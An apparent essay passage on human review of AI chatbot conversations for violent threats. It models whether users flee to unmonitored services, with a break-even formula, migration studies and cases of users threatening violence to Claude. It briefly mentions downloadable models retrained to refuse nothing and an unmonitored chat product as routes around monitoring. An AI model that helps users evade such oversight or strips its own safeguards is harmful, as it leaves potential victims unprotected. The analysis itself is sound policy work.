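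The closest evidence is the experiment with teenagers, in which exceptions to a doctor's promise of confidentiality made them less likely to return but no less willing to disclose. The nurse might think the exception doesn't apply to her, but the father who is afraid of what he might do to his son would know it was written for people like him. On this evidence, a narrow exception would probably not deter most ordinary confidences, but it would deter many of the ones it is meant to catch.

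A company could reduce the effect by letting users choose. Someone who fears his own temper could agree in advance to let the service alert a brother or a therapist if he became dangerous. That would suit people who want to be stopped, but a person determined to carry out an attack would decline.

### Moving to services that nobody monitors

If people who expect to be reported move to a service without reviewers, monitoring achieves less than it appears to. They may also end up using a less safe model, since anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable one, and people share versions retrained to refuse nothing.

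The break-even calculation for human review assumed that dangerous people who stopped confiding got no help anywhere. Suppose instead that they all move to another chatbot, and let u be the chance that this one averts the harm. If it encourages or equips the attacker, u is negative. With h, d and p as before, review prevents more harm than it causes if

p > (h − u) × d / (1 − d)

If h is 0.10 and d is 0.20, and the other chatbot has no effect either way, the threshold is still 0.025. If the other chatbot does as much harm as the first one does good (u = −0.10), the threshold doubles to 0.05. If it calms people just as well as the first (u = 0.10), the threshold falls to zero, because the people who leave lose nothing. Where they go therefore matters a great deal. They are much better off with a sealed service that still refuses harmful requests and offers a crisis line than with a model whose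 safeguards have been removed.

There seems to be no study of how many chatbot users have moved for this reason. Jesse Van Rootselaar is one suggestive case, but she complained about ChatGPT's caution rather than its reviewers.

Evidence on whether users move to another service after a crackdown is mixed. After police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, in 2020, many of its customers moved to a rival called Sky ECC, which police then also broke into. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit took action against them. Both became much less active because many members didn't follow. One of them, a group of Donald Trump's supporters, also showed more signs of hostility and radicalization, so some of those who moved may have become more extreme.

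Chatbot users who threaten violence often seem more like the people who stay on a monitored service than those who leave for a more private one. The woman in Florida and the man in Namyangju typed their threats to Claude from accounts the police could trace, and neither seems to have considered switching. Monitoring will probably keep finding impulsive people like them, though careful planners are more likely to leave.

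Until recently, a user who wanted to avoid monitoring had to find a downloadable model, run it on a good computer and accept worse answers. Incognito Chat puts a capable, unmonitored model inside an app that billions of people already have, so switching now takes little effort. Meta will have no record of what users type, so it will be hard to find out whether many dangerous people switch.
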